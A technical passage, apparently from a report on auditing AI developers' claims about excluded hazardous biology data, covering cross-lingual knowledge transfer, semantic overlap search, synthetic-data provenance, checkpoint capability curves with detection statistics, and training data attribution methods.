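Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, looked at real facts. They took a 572-million-weight model that had trained on English and continued its training on about 60 billion tokens of Persian, after removing text about the subjects of 500 facts. They tested the model in Persian with five plausible options per question:

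| Persian training data | Accuracy in Persian |
|---|---|
| None | 26.0% |
| Everything | 46.6% |
| Sentences that name both the subject and the answer removed | 40.0% |
| All sentences that name the subject removed | 32.4% |
| A similar amount of other text removed at random | 47.2% |

The model whose Persian training data left out the subjects scored only 6.4 points higher than the model trained without Persian. Facts about subjects that appeared fewer than 1,000 times in the English data hardly transferred, and the specialized details in hazardous papers are probably rare too.

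If this holds for larger models, a model trained on translated papers would be able to answer questions about their content mainly in the language of the translation. A verifier that asks only in English could miss this, so it should also ask in the other languages of the declared data. The larger gains that Abbas and colleagues measured may be due to their setup, which exposed already pretrained models to the test questions themselves.

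In the Persian experiment, removing every sentence that paired a subject with the answer still left about half of what the model had learned from Persian text that mentioned the subjects. Oji and colleagues suspect that it picked up the facts from the surrounding sentences. Reviewers of declared data should therefore judge whole documents, because looking only for sentences that state an excluded fact would miss much of the text that teaches it.

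### Searching the declared data by meaning

The usual way to check for overlap is to search for shared n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or tokens that appear in both texts. This takes little compute and is worth doing even when the developer vouches for a source. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the researchers assumed one collection of logic problems was for testing only and didn't check it. They later found that 175 of the 450 test problems shared a run of 13 tokens with the training data. Their training data also contained English originals of questions in another language, so they had to run the check in both languages.

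An n-gram search does not find paraphrases. *Excess Separability* (2026) cites experiments in which such a search missed reworded test questions that still raised scores, and concludes that overlap search is incomplete even with access to the whole training set. *MultiSynt/MT* reports removing text that shared runs of 8 to 13 tokens with common benchmarks, but acknowledges that translated questions can escape this search.

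To cover other languages, the verifier can translate the papers before matching, which takes far less work than translating the training data. In 36 languages, the 20,000 papers would come to about 7 billion tokens, less than 0.1% of a ten-trillion-token run. But two translators rarely choose the same words, so the verifier would need a search that tolerates differences in wording better than n-gram matching does.

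One option is soft matching, which finds phrases made of similar words. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) applies it to a web dataset of 1.4 trillion tokens and flags reworded test questions that exact search misses. Each token added to the search phrase multiplies the number of lookups by about 2.3, so five more tokens multiply it by about 64. Without the system's shortcuts, five more tokens would multiply it by about 3,700.

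A search can also match passages by meaning, regardless of word order. It does this with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for passages with similar meanings. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) computed embeddings for 260 gigabytes of training text, retrieved the passages closest to each test question, and had a language model judge a sample of the pairs. Computing the embeddings took about two days on eight H100 graphics processors. At roughly four bytes per token, the text for a ten-trillion-token training run is about 154 times larger, so embedding it would take 1,000 of these processors about two and a half days, which is a small amount of computing compared with training a frontier model.

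On programming problems, the judge recognized at least 96% of the exact or equivalent pairs. When one problem was only a subset of the other, it missed 16.5% of the pairs in one benchmark and 30.4% in another. It also wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of the unrelated pairs. If a verifier retrieved the ten closest passages for each biology paper, the judge would have 200,000 pairs to check. At that rate, up to 11,000 of them could be false alarms that experts would have to read, though the error rates for biology could be quite different.

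### Text written by another model

Developers also train on synthetic data, which is text or images that another model generated. A verifier may want to know whether a model trained on the output of a particular generator. Xie, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Training Data Provenance Verification*, built a test of this kind for image classifiers, called TrainProVe. It works as follows:

1. Use the generator to make two sets of labelled pictures from different prompts.
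2. Train a "shadow" classifier on the first set.
3. Measure the accuracy of the shadow classifier and the suspect classifier on batches from the second set.
4. Use a statistical test for outliers to check whether the suspect's average accuracy is unusually low compared with the shadow's. If it isn't, conclude that the suspect trained on the generator's pictures.

This method relies on the idea that models trained on similar data perform similarly on a test set. Xie and colleagues tried it on four image generators. For each generator, they checked 64 classifiers trained on its pictures and 256 trained on real photographs or another generator's pictures. The method was right 99.7% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 99.2% on CIFAR-100, two sets of small images. In a CIFAR-10 experiment where half the training pictures were real, it still identified all 64 classifiers trained on the generator's pictures.

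On larger pictures from 100 categories of ImageNet, accuracy fell to 78.6%. Only one classifier in five had trained on the generator in question, so always answering "no" would have been right 80% of the time.

Xie and colleagues leave text to future work, and their method would be hard to use in pretraining audits. It compares accuracy on a classifier's single task, and a language model has no single task to compare. In their tests, generated pictures also made up at least half of the classifier's training data, while rewrites of the biology papers might make up 0.002% or less of a language model's. The test also can't tell rewritten biology papers from harmless text by the same generator, because it identifies only the generator. It would be more useful for checking a broad claim, such as that a developer used no text from a certain model.

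A model that generates synthetic data can draw hazardous knowledge from its prompt, including any document the developer pasted into it, or from its own weights. For declared synthetic data, the verifier therefore needs the prompts and source documents as well as the generated text. Exact matching then becomes useful again because the verifier can search the source documents for the original papers.

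The verifier also has to check that the declared prompts produced the text. It could rerun the generator on a random sample of the documents, with the same settings and random seed. If 1% of the generated documents have a falsely declared origin, a sample of 299 has a 95% chance of including at least one. If only 20,000 in a billion do, the sample would have to be about 150,000 for the same chance. When different hardware prevents an exact match, the verifier could check the probability the generator assigns to each text, given the declared prompt. The developer could also include hashes of the prompts and sources when it computes the certified seed, so that it could not invent them after training.

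Excluded knowledge could also come from the generator's own weights. If the generator's developer saved a transcript, the verifier can audit it with the same tests, and can ask the generator questions about hazardous biology. A generator that does no better than guessing, like the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance*, is unlikely to add such knowledge that wasn't in its prompt. But many developers use another company's model, and that company may not share its training data or checkpoints. The generator may also have trained on an older model's output, which the verifier would then have to trace. Where records are missing, the verifier has to rely on searching the generated text by meaning.

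## Looking for capability jumps between checkpoints

A search by meaning covers only the declared data. If a developer trained on undeclared rewrites of the biology papers, the verifier may not have the rewritten text, but the model may answer questions about the papers' content better than before. The verifier can test what the model knows at each checkpoint and look for a segment where its hazardous knowledge rose more than the declared data would explain.

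The verifier:

1. chooses a set of hazard-related questions and a scoring rule before it sees any results;
2. puts the same questions to every checkpoint and plots the scores;
3. draws the curve it would expect from the declared data;
4. subtracts the expected rise in each segment from the measured one, and retrains the segments with large unexplained rises.

Testing 144 checkpoints on 1,000 four-choice questions takes little compute. At about 100 tokens for each question-option pair, the checkpoints would process about 58 million tokens in total, which takes less compute than training on 20 million. The validation-loss screen averages over all kinds of text, so a gain in one subject hardly changes it.

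### Where the expected curve comes from

The verifier could train a reference model on the declared data and use its scores as the expected curve, but the run would have to be shorter or the model smaller than the developer's.

A shorter run is a misleading reference for a checkpoint from a longer run. *EvoLM* (2025) compared models trained for a total of 20 or 40 billion tokens with checkpoints taken at the same points in a 160-billion-token run, and the checkpoints scored consistently worse. The short runs had completed their learning-rate schedules, while the long run was still in the middle of its own. A verifier who used a short run as the reference would expect too high a score from the checkpoint, and could miss a score that was too high for the claimed training data to explain.

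Smaller models may lack abilities that larger ones develop. *Pythia* (2023), which introduced the Pythia models, measured how much better they multiplied numbers that were common in the training data than numbers that were rare. The table gives this gap in percentage points for prompts with four worked examples.

| Training step | 160 million weights | 1 billion | 2.8 billion | 12 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
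| 13,000 | 2.8 | 7.8 | 12.6 | 13.2 |
| 39,000 | 7.0 | 11.8 | 33.6 | 29.0 |
| 91,000 | 11.2 | 11.0 | 46.4 | 58.0 |
| 143,000 | 8.6 | 12.8 | 66.0 | 75.6 |

All four models trained on the same data, but the effect of number frequency grew greatly in the two larger models and hardly at all in the model with 1 billion weights. A verifier who used the smaller model as a reference could mistake a larger model's legitimate progress for hidden training.

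Even a reference run of the right size and length would differ somewhat from the original if it used another seed. *PolyPythias* (2025) trained Pythia models at five sizes with ten seeds each and found that training was largely stable, with some outliers. The verifier can estimate this variation without extra runs by measuring how much benchmark scores fluctuate between the last few checkpoints of a run. *Signal and Noise* (2025) found that, across benchmarks, this fluctuation was strongly correlated with the variation between runs with different starting weights or data orders (R² values of 0.82 and 0.86).

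The verifier can also use the same model's progress in neighbouring subjects as a control. *Deep Ignorance* used two such controls from MMLU, one covering 53 subjects unrelated to the filtered text and the other covering high-school and college biology. The biology control excluded virology and medical genetics because they overlap too much with the hazard questions in WMDP. If a control is too close to the hazardous subject, the hidden papers raise both curves and the excess shrinks. If it is too far away, ordinary biology text in the declared data causes a rise that looks unexplained.

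### Jumps that come from the scoring

A sudden rise in a score doesn't always mean a sudden rise in knowledge. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, and argued that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of the jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers.

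Steady improvement can look like a sudden jump in scores. Suppose a model must get all five steps of a task right to score. If its chance of getting each step right rises steadily from 50% to 70% to 90%, its chance of completing the task goes from 3% to 17% to 59%. The same can happen with multiple-choice questions. If the probability of the correct answer rises from 0.22 to 0.25, 0.28 and 0.31 while the best wrong answer stays at 0.30, the model scores zero at the first three checkpoints and one at the fourth. A set of varied questions smooths this out because the model starts getting them right at different checkpoints, but it may start getting very similar questions right at almost the same time.

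Later work found jumps that the choice of scoring measure doesn't explain. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) scored intermediate checkpoints on MMLU and C-Eval by accuracy, by the probability of the correct answer, and by the Brier score (the squared error of the predicted probabilities). All three measures began to improve once the pretraining loss fell below a certain level. A 2025 survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, concludes that continuous measures smooth out some jumps but not others.

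The verifier should plot the probabilities the model assigns to correct answers next to its accuracy. If only accuracy jumps, the scoring probably explains it. If both jump, the verifier can check whether unrelated subjects jumped at the same checkpoint, since a threshold in the overall loss should affect many subjects at once.

### How steadily knowledge grows in public models

Pythia and OLMo are the most useful public series because their developers published both the checkpoints and the training data. Besides its regular checkpoints, Pythia has ten from the first 512 steps of training.

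A model's knowledge grows fastest early in training, and at different rates for different kinds of facts. *Time Course MechInterp* (2025) tested 40 checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on facts whose answers were places or names. Accuracy on places reached 80% at the fifth checkpoint, but accuracy on names didn't reach that level until the fourteenth. The correct name was often among the model's ten most likely answers before it ranked first. A verifier who counts only first-ranked answers would therefore conclude that the model learned such facts later than it did.

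*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* likewise found larger changes early in OLMo's training, so the researchers tested checkpoints every 1,000 steps up to step 50,000 and every 5,000 after that. Small models are also noisier early in training. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024), the researchers added new facts to the training of OLMo models at several stages. The 1-billion-weight model's learning curves fluctuated far more at the 170-billion-token stage than at later stages, and far more than the 7-billion-weight model's.

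Pythia shows only the early part of this process. According to *Knowledge Entropy Decay during Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition* (2024), Pythia was trained on about 10% as many tokens as OLMo. The 1-billion-weight OLMo model got better at picking up new knowledge until about 15% of the way through its data, then got worse. Pythia's training ended before that point. A verifier who calibrated only on Pythia could therefore expect too steep a curve late in a long run.

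Models also learn some knowledge late in honest training. In *What Improves During Pretraining?*, Su, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared eight models that differed only in the year of the web pages they trained on, from 2017 to 2024. For each of 16,239 test questions, they measured how much the loss on the question and its correct answer varied across the eight models. High variation suggests that the web covers that knowledge unevenly from year to year. They then tracked high- and low-variation questions through the checkpoints of six other models, including Pythia and OLMo.

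The two groups of questions started out about equal, but by the end the high-variation questions were ahead in 34 of 36 combinations of model and test. Their average lead was 7.3 points on a scale where guessing scores zero. It fell to 3.7 points after a correction for difficulty, and to 1.4 after a stricter one. Each curve came from a single training run, and the faster late growth was not statistically significant after averaging within the four model families. Still, the result is a reason for caution when using a neighbouring subject as a control. If questions about hazardous biology behave like the high-variation group, scores on them could rise faster than scores on ordinary biology even if the developer hid no training data.

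As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a curve of hazardous knowledge across pretraining checkpoints. The closest studies concern harmful behaviour. *harmfulness directions in olmo 1*, a post on the forum LessWrong, found that the representations of different kinds of harm in OLMo's activations changed at the same times. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tested twelve OLMo 3 checkpoints, from the pretrained model through the later training that teaches it to answer users. In one branch, the rate of unsafe answers on a set of harmful requests fell from 39.0% to 3.0% after training on example answers, rose after training on preferred answers, and ended at 3.9% after reinforcement learning. These changes reflect the model's willingness to answer and are weak evidence of what it knows.

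Most of the models in *Deep Ignorance* come with intermediate checkpoints, so anyone could fill this gap by running the WMDP questions on checkpoints from the filtered and unfiltered models. The difference between their score curves would show how hazardous knowledge builds up when the training data contains it.

### How large a rise has to be

Suppose the verifier asks 1,000 questions and a checkpoint gets 30% right. The standard error of the score is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 1,000), or 1.45 percentage points. If the next checkpoint's score is independent, the standard error of the difference is √2 times as large, or 2.05 points. A rise of 5 points is then 2.4 standard errors, which would happen by chance about 0.7% of the time.

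Pythia's schedule gives 143 pairs of checkpoints. At a false-alarm rate of 0.7% per pair, an honest run would produce about one false alarm on average (143 × 0.7% ≈ 1), so a jump that looks convincing for one pair is weaker evidence when all the pairs are checked.

The simplest correction divides the acceptable risk by the number of comparisons. To keep the chance of any false alarm at 5%, the verifier would accept a risk of 0.035% per comparison, so a rise would count as a jump only if it were at least 3.4 standard errors, or about 7 points. Such corrections often change the conclusion. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, reanalysed the MMLU scores of nine models and found that three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were no longer significant after a correction for all 36 possible comparisons.

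The independence assumption wastes information, because the verifier asks both checkpoints the same questions. Most answers probably stay the same from one checkpoint to the next, and only the changed ones matter. If a share b of the questions goes from wrong to right and a share c from right to wrong, the standard error of the rise on n questions is

√( (b + c − (b − c)²) / n )

With 75 questions newly right and 25 newly wrong, accuracy rises by 5 points with a standard error of 0.99 points. Chance alone would almost never produce a rise of 5 standard errors, even in 143 comparisons.

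The table shows what pairing gains if 10% of the answers change, and what happens with fewer questions. WMDP's chemistry set has only 408.

| Questions | Standard error of a rise | Rise needed for an alarm | True rise with a 95% chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000, treated as independent | 2.0 points | 6.9 points | 10.3 points |
| 1,000, paired | 1.0 | 3.4 | 5.0 |
| 408, treated as independent | 3.2 | 10.9 | 16.2 |
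| 408, paired | 1.6 | 5.3 | 7.9 |

Published hazard tests also have wider confidence intervals when they contain fewer questions. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a safety evaluation of a coding model, the 95% intervals on WMDP scores were about ±2 points for the 1,273 biology questions and more than ±4 points for the smaller chemistry set.

Log-probabilities make the test even more sensitive because they capture partial progress. The verifier computes each question's margin, the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of the best wrong one. Suppose the margins follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and 30% of them are positive. Over one segment, the average margin rises by 0.1, and the change on individual questions has a standard deviation of 0.5. With 1,000 questions, the standard error of the average change is 0.5 / √1,000, or 0.016, so the rise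 is about 6 standard errors. Accuracy would rise by only about 3.6 points, or 3 standard errors with pairing, just short of the alarm threshold. The verifier would need about four times as many questions to get the same sensitivity from accuracy.

These calculations can still understate the uncertainty. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40% to 60% too small. If that applied here, the true standard error would be 1.7 to 2.5 times as large, and the paired 5-point rise would be only 2 to 3 standard errors. One cause is treating several versions of the same question, or several questions drawn from one paper, as separate evidence, so the verifier should count each such cluster as one unit.

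Pairing also doesn't remove the ordinary fluctuations of training. Even in an honestly reported run, a model's true score can rise by 2 points at one checkpoint and fall back at the next. The verifier can measure the score's typical change between neighbouring checkpoints in the same run, and judge jumps against that change when it is larger than the calculated standard error. It can also check whether a rise lasts by comparing the average of three checkpoints before the segment with the average of three after it, but this may weaken a real signal if the model quickly forgets what it learned.

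The right threshold depends on what happens after an alarm. Retraining one segment out of 143 takes about 0.7% of the original compute, so a verifier who is only deciding where to look can tolerate a false alarm or two. Accusing a developer would require much stronger evidence, which retraining can supply.

### Innocent reasons for a rise

A new training stage is the most likely innocent cause of a jump. The final stage of *Deep Ignorance* raised the learning rate to 25 times its value at the end of the main stage, then lowered it to zero. It also changed the data mixture to include about 30% academic text and 20% instructions and answers. A verifier should expect a jump at such a boundary, and needs a reference that includes the same change. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) used checkpoints of the 7-billion-weight OLMo 2 model from the end of pretraining, at 3,896 billion tokens,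 and from 5, 13, 26 and 50 billion tokens into the next stage. Running hazard questions on these public checkpoints would show how much an openly documented change of stage can raise the score.

Practice with the question format also raises scores. *Deep Ignorance* further trained two finished models on 98,764 multiple-choice documents, after removing text that matched a list of biology terms. Accuracy on the 868 stricter WMDP questions rose by about 2 points in both the filtered and the unfiltered model. The 405 questions excluded from that set as guessable are even more prone to inflated scores. The unfiltered model got 73% of them right, compared with 43% of the rest. A verifier should drop such questions or hide the options.

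Text can also raise a hazard score without teaching correct facts. When the same researchers trained filtered models on deliberately false documents about biological threats, the models' hazard scores often went up. The researchers suspect the models became familiar enough with biological language to guess better.

Finally, not all hazard questions test hazardous knowledge. *Token Buncher* (2025) notes that a significant portion of WMDP covers harmless specialist knowledge. In *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026), reviewers judged 20 of 128 sampled cybersecurity questions not dangerous. If the biology set had the same proportion of harmless questions, and training on ordinary textbooks raised accuracy on them from 30% to 60%, the overall score would rise by 4.7 points, nearly as much as the 5-point rise in the example.

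### Knowledge that causes no jump

If a developer spread the biology papers evenly through the run, the score would rise gradually. Even if the papers added 10 points by the end, each of 143 segments would contribute only 0.07 points, a fourteenth of the standard error with pairing. The verifier would have to compare long stretches of the curve with a reference, and errors in the expected curve would matter much more than sampling noise.

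Papers concentrated in one segment might not cause a visible jump either. In *Deep Ignorance*, billions of tokens of flagged text changed scores by only about 6 to 12 points. The smallest change the test can reliably detect is 3 to 5 points, and the 20,000 biology papers, used once, could easily add less than that, at least in a model that small.

The questions may also fail to bring out what the model knows. WMDP doesn't test knowledge of subjects it doesn't cover, so a verifier with copies of the excluded papers should write questions about their findings and keep them secret. The model may also know an answer but refuse to give it, especially after safety training. In the *Code World Model* report, one comparison model refused 0.6% of the biology questions and 1.7% of the chemistry ones. Scoring the probability of each answer avoids refusals, but safety training can still change those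 probabilities. Pretraining checkpoints are usually easier to test because they haven't had safety training, though many can't follow instructions and need a few worked examples in the prompt.

A flat curve is weak evidence that the developer's claim is true. A sharp rise is more useful because it shows the verifier which segment to retrain, and retraining does not depend on the choice of test questions.

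## Tracing a model's knowledge back to training documents

A jump in hazardous knowledge points the verifier to a segment, but it doesn't identify the documents that caused the jump. Training data attribution methods are meant to identify them by giving each training document an influence score, which estimates how much training on that document changed the model's behaviour on a given question.

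### From a gradient to a score

The direct way to measure a document's influence is to retrain the model without it and compare the two models' losses on the question. This takes a full training run per document, so researchers estimate the difference from gradients.

By the update rule, training on a document d shifts the weights by −η∇L(d), so to a first approximation the loss on a question q falls by

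η · ∇L(d) · ∇L(q)

where the last product is a dot product (multiply matching entries and add the results). If the two gradients point in similar directions, the step that improves the model's prediction of the document also improves its answer. If q is the document itself, the formula gives the gain that the memorization tests look for. Eichin and colleagues used the same kind of estimate in their study of forgetting.

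Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, built a method called TracIn on this formula. Ideally, one would add up the effect over every step that used d. Since developers save only some of the weights along the way, the practical version uses the checkpoints:

TracIn(d, q) = Σᵢ ηᵢ · ∇L(d, Wᵢ) · ∇L(q, Wᵢ)

Here ηᵢ is the learning rate in the segment that ends at checkpoint Wᵢ. Suppose a model has two weights and two checkpoints, and the verifier scores documents A and B on one question:

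| | Checkpoint 1 (η = 0.10) | Checkpoint 2 (η = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient on the question | (1, 0.5) | (1, −0.5) |
| Gradient on A | (2, −1) | (0.4, 0.2) |
| Dot product for A | 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 | 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 |
| Gradient on B | (−1, 0.4) | (0.5, −1) |
| Dot product for B | −1 + 0.2 = −0.8 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 |

Document A scores 0.10 × 1.5 + 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.165, so training on it should help the model answer. Document B scores 0.10 × (−0.8) + 0.05 × 1.0 = −0.03, so training on it should hurt slightly. Using only the last checkpoint would have ranked B above A.

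The same problem appeared in a test on a small classifier of handwritten digits. Garima and colleagues found that scores from one checkpoint in the middle of training matched the step-by-step calculation better than scores from the last checkpoint. Late in training the loss flattens and its gradients shrink. Adding checkpoints improved the match further, especially those from periods when the loss was falling fast.

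The formula assumes that training uses every document once between each pair of consecutive checkpoints. A pretraining run with a single pass through the data uses each document in only one of those intervals. If the run used A in the first interval, only the 0.15 from checkpoint 1 estimates an effect that training on A actually had. The remaining 0.015 estimates the effect that training on A again would have had.

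### Scaling up to pretraining

A gradient has one number for every weight, so storing the gradient of one passage for a model with 8 billion weights takes 32 gigabytes at four bytes per number. Newer methods therefore multiply each gradient by random matrices to make it much shorter, which roughly preserves the dot products between gradients.

Most of these methods also derive from influence functions, which Koh and Liang adapted to deep learning in 2017. An influence function inserts the inverse of the Hessian between the two gradients in the dot product. The Hessian is a table of how the gradient changes as each weight changes, and its inverse corrects for the shape of the loss around the final weights. For 8 billion weights, the table would have 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries, so every large-scale method approximates it.

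Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, applied these ideas to an 8-billion-weight model and all 160 billion tokens of its training text. Their method, TrackStar, stores 65,536 numbers for each of 365 million passages, which takes 87 terabytes. They tested it on 5,415 facts, such as the country where a college is located, and checked whether a passage stating the fact appeared among the ten highest-scoring ones:

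| Method | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten |
|---|---|
| Plain gradient dot product | 1.5% |
| The same, with every gradient scaled to equal length | 39.3% |
| TrackStar, which also discounts patterns shared by all the questions | 51.5% |
| BM25, an ordinary keyword search | 84.5% |

Keyword search was much better at finding passages that stated the fact, but the passages TrackStar found had more effect on the model. When Chang and colleagues took one further training step on a retrieved passage, the probability of the correct answer rose by an average of 2.11 percentage points for TrackStar's passages and 0.83 for the keyword search's. Many influential passages did not state the fact at all. For example, the model correctly answered that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, but the top passage was about a different Alemayehu, a professor who had worked on Ethiopian human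 rights.

Later work has mostly reduced the storage needed. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) kept a simplified version of each compressed gradient. For a 7-billion-weight OLMo 3 model and 2.2 million fine-tuning examples, this cut storage from 1,639 to 81 gibibytes and the time to score 1,000 questions from 782 to 36 seconds, with a small loss of quality. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (Heo, Rosser and Kim, 2026) kept only one bit per number and applied the method to fine-tuned OLMo 2 models with up to 32 billion weights. For their largest models, both studies traced only fine-tuning data, which is a tiny fraction of the size of pretraining data.

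### Checking the scores by retraining

A good influence score should predict what happens when someone removes documents and trains again. Researchers usually check this by training many models on random subsets of the data. For each subset, they add up the included documents' scores and compare the total with the retrained model's loss on the question. The result is a rank correlation across subsets, where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means none.

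Li and colleagues used five GPT-2 models trained on each of 100 random halves of a dataset. Their best version got a correlation of 0.34, and a slower method that takes 20 hours to answer a batch of questions got 0.39. When they removed single examples from a dataset of only 1,024, the correlation was 0.40. *MAGIC* (2025) reports correlations near 1.0 for removing 1% of the data, where older methods stayed below 0.4, although its accuracy falls when 20% is removed. Methods of this type scale poorly to many questions, according to *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026).

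Checks on pretraining are rarer and less encouraging. *STRIDE* (2026) trained language models with up to 1.38 billion weights on up to 18.2 billion tokens, using 256 subsets of the data for each size. Plain word overlap had a correlation of only about 0.09. *STRIDE* reports that its own method does better, but its largest model is far smaller than a frontier model.

Sindlinger and colleagues tested more directly whether the scores identify the right documents. They trained one model on data that included text with a chosen property, such as a grammatical construction or a particular fact, and another with all such text removed. After comparing the two models to find which abilities depended on that text, they checked whether three influence methods ranked it highly, using training sets of 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. The top-ranked documents were relevant on average but did not always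 have the chosen property.

Tracing is harder when many documents state the same fact. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen model with 4 billion weights on invented facts, so they knew which documents taught each one. TRAK, a widely used method, recovered about 90% of the right documents when each fact appeared in one document, but less than 10% when each appeared in 50 differently worded documents. Adding decoy documents phrased like the questions reduced its recall to nearly zero.

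They traced much of the failure to the loss function. If the model already gives a word probability p, the usual loss multiplies that word's gradient by 1 − p, so at 99% confidence the gradient shrinks to a hundredth of its length. The words that state a well-learned fact therefore contribute little, and averaging over a whole document dilutes them further. Dropping this factor and scoring only the most influential words in each document raised recall by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method. Dropping the factor also helped on an existing benchmark of real facts. When Yu and colleagues removed the documents TRAK ranked highest and retrained, accuracy fell by 40% with the factor dropped, compared with 8% with it kept.

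### Looking for the same words

OLMoTrace (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) finds the longest stretches of a model's answer that appear word for word in the training data, without using gradients. To make this fast, it sorts every position in the data alphabetically by the text that follows, so a search needs only about 40 steps in each part of the index. It keeps the stretches made of the rarest words and shows up to ten documents for each.

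For a 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, OLMoTrace searches 4.6 trillion training tokens in an average of 4.46 seconds per answer, using one machine with no GPU and 40 terabytes of fast disk. At the same storage per token, a ten-trillion-token run would need about 87 terabytes. An automated judge rated the top document OLMoTrace returned as relevant in 63% of 98 conversations.

Liu and colleagues warn that a match doesn't show that the document caused the answer. A missing match is also only weak evidence that the training data didn't influence the answer, because models usually paraphrase. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) found little word-for-word overlap between an OLMo 2 model's moral reasoning and its training data. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that renaming variables prevented OLMoTrace from finding the source of longer passages.

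### When the source is missing

All these tools search only documents that the verifier already has. If the developer trained on undeclared biology papers, an influence method will still rank the declared documents and put one of them first, with no sign that the true source is missing. The verifier can still use attribution in three ways, but each has to account for the possibility that the model worked out an answer from general knowledge without having seen a source that states it.

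#### Knowledge with no visible support

The verifier writes questions about specific findings in the excluded papers, selects those the model answers correctly, and searches the declared data for text the model could have learned the answers from. If the search finds no such text for an answer, the model may have trained on undeclared data, and the verifier should investigate further.

Such leads also appear when a developer has disclosed all its training data. In the TrackStar experiment, the researchers had all the training data, but keyword search found no supporting passage in its top ten results for 15.5% of the facts. The model answered 29% of the questions wrong, so that 15.5% includes some facts it got wrong. If a model correctly answers 300 questions about the biology papers and the search has a similar failure rate, about 47 answers will look unsupported even if the developer hid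 nothing.

A model would infer some of those answers. TrackStar's model gave the right native language for a Dutch writer, but the top passage gave only his birthplace, Amsterdam. Sindlinger and colleagues cite earlier work in which models recalled facts whose subject and answer never appeared together in the training data. That work attributed this to models guessing common answers and transferring what they know about related facts.

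There is also evidence that models can infer only a limited amount beyond their training data. Sindlinger and colleagues trained a model on 5.6 billion tokens that gave little support for a set of 7,731 facts. Choosing from about 32 options on average, it got 3.6% of them right, which is close to guessing. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* had trained on plenty of other science, but did little better than guessing when the answer options were hidden. These models were small, and a frontier model can probably infer more.

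To measure how often the model answers correctly by inference, the verifier can write matching control questions about similar papers that appeared after the developer collected its data. The model cannot have trained on those papers. If it gets 34% of 1,000 control questions right and 40% of 1,000 questions about the excluded papers, the difference is 2.8 standard errors. The difference could still come from textbooks or news articles in the declared data that discuss the excluded papers, so the verifier has to search for those too. Arbitrary details, such as a sample's four-digit catalogue number, are harder to infer. A model that gets several such numbers exactly right almost certainly trained on them somewhere.

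A proof by Garima and colleagues makes the argument more formal. If every training step uses one example, the exact effects of all the examples on the model's loss on a question add up to the total fall in that loss. A verifier could in principle add up the effects of the declared documents and attribute any shortfall to undeclared ones. But this would require the weights at every step, and estimates from saved checkpoints would probably have errors much larger than the effect of a few thousand papers.

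#### Scoring the excluded papers

A verifier with copies of the 20,000 papers can compute influence scores for them as well. Garima and colleagues note that the formula is valid for documents outside the training data, but for these documents it estimates the effect they would have had if the developer had used them at each checkpoint. A high score for a biology paper therefore shows only that training on it would help with the question, not that the developer trained on it.

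The score can even be misleadingly low, because a paper the model has already learned well produces a small gradient and therefore a small plain dot product. Scaling all gradients to equal length removes this effect, but the score then measures only how closely the paper and the question are related. Relevant papers would therefore score highly even if the model had inferred the answer.

Influence scores are more useful for choosing which papers to check. If the model knows certain findings unusually well, the verifier can rank the papers by their influence on questions about those findings, then check the memorization scores of the top few hundred. Unlike influence scores, memorization scores depend on what data the developer used.

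#### Re-running the segment where the knowledge entered

As with the capability curves, verifiers can retrain the segment where the loss on their questions fell most. *TRAK* (2023) describes a benchmark for fine-tuned models that starts similarly, using only facts that a model answers correctly after training but not before.

Suppose the average loss on the correct answers was 3.20 before the segment and 3.00 after it. If the retrained checkpoint has a loss of 3.01, the declared data explains almost the whole improvement, whether the model read the answers or inferred them. If the loss is 3.18, something else caused most of the improvement, provided honest re-runs normally agree much more closely than that. This test controls for inference better than the other two because the retrained model has the same general knowledge and can draw the same conclusions from the declared text. However,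 it would miss inference from papers hidden in earlier segments, because retraining starts from a checkpoint already trained on those papers and the same inference would appear in the re-run.

Retraining also lets the verifier make better use of its copies of the papers, because a retrained segment can serve as the kind of comparison run that let Banaei and colleagues detect training on a collection with only 13 matched pairs of documents. The verifier can compute the loss on all the excluded papers, and on similar unseen ones, at both the reported and the retrained checkpoint. A lower loss on the excluded papers than on the unseen ones, found only at the reported checkpoint, points to hidden training.

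If only a fraction f of the papers went into that segment, the average advantage is multiplied by f, and the verifier needs about 13/f² pairs. With 20,000 pairs, f can be as low as 2.5%, or about 500 papers. Those papers would add 0.05% to a 10-billion-token segment, a hundredth of the smallest addition Choi and colleagues detected in GPT-2 by comparing weights. None of these studies tried this, and the figure depends on the OLMo 2 result carrying over to ordinary pretraining. The test would still miss papers scattered over the whole run.

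### What it costs

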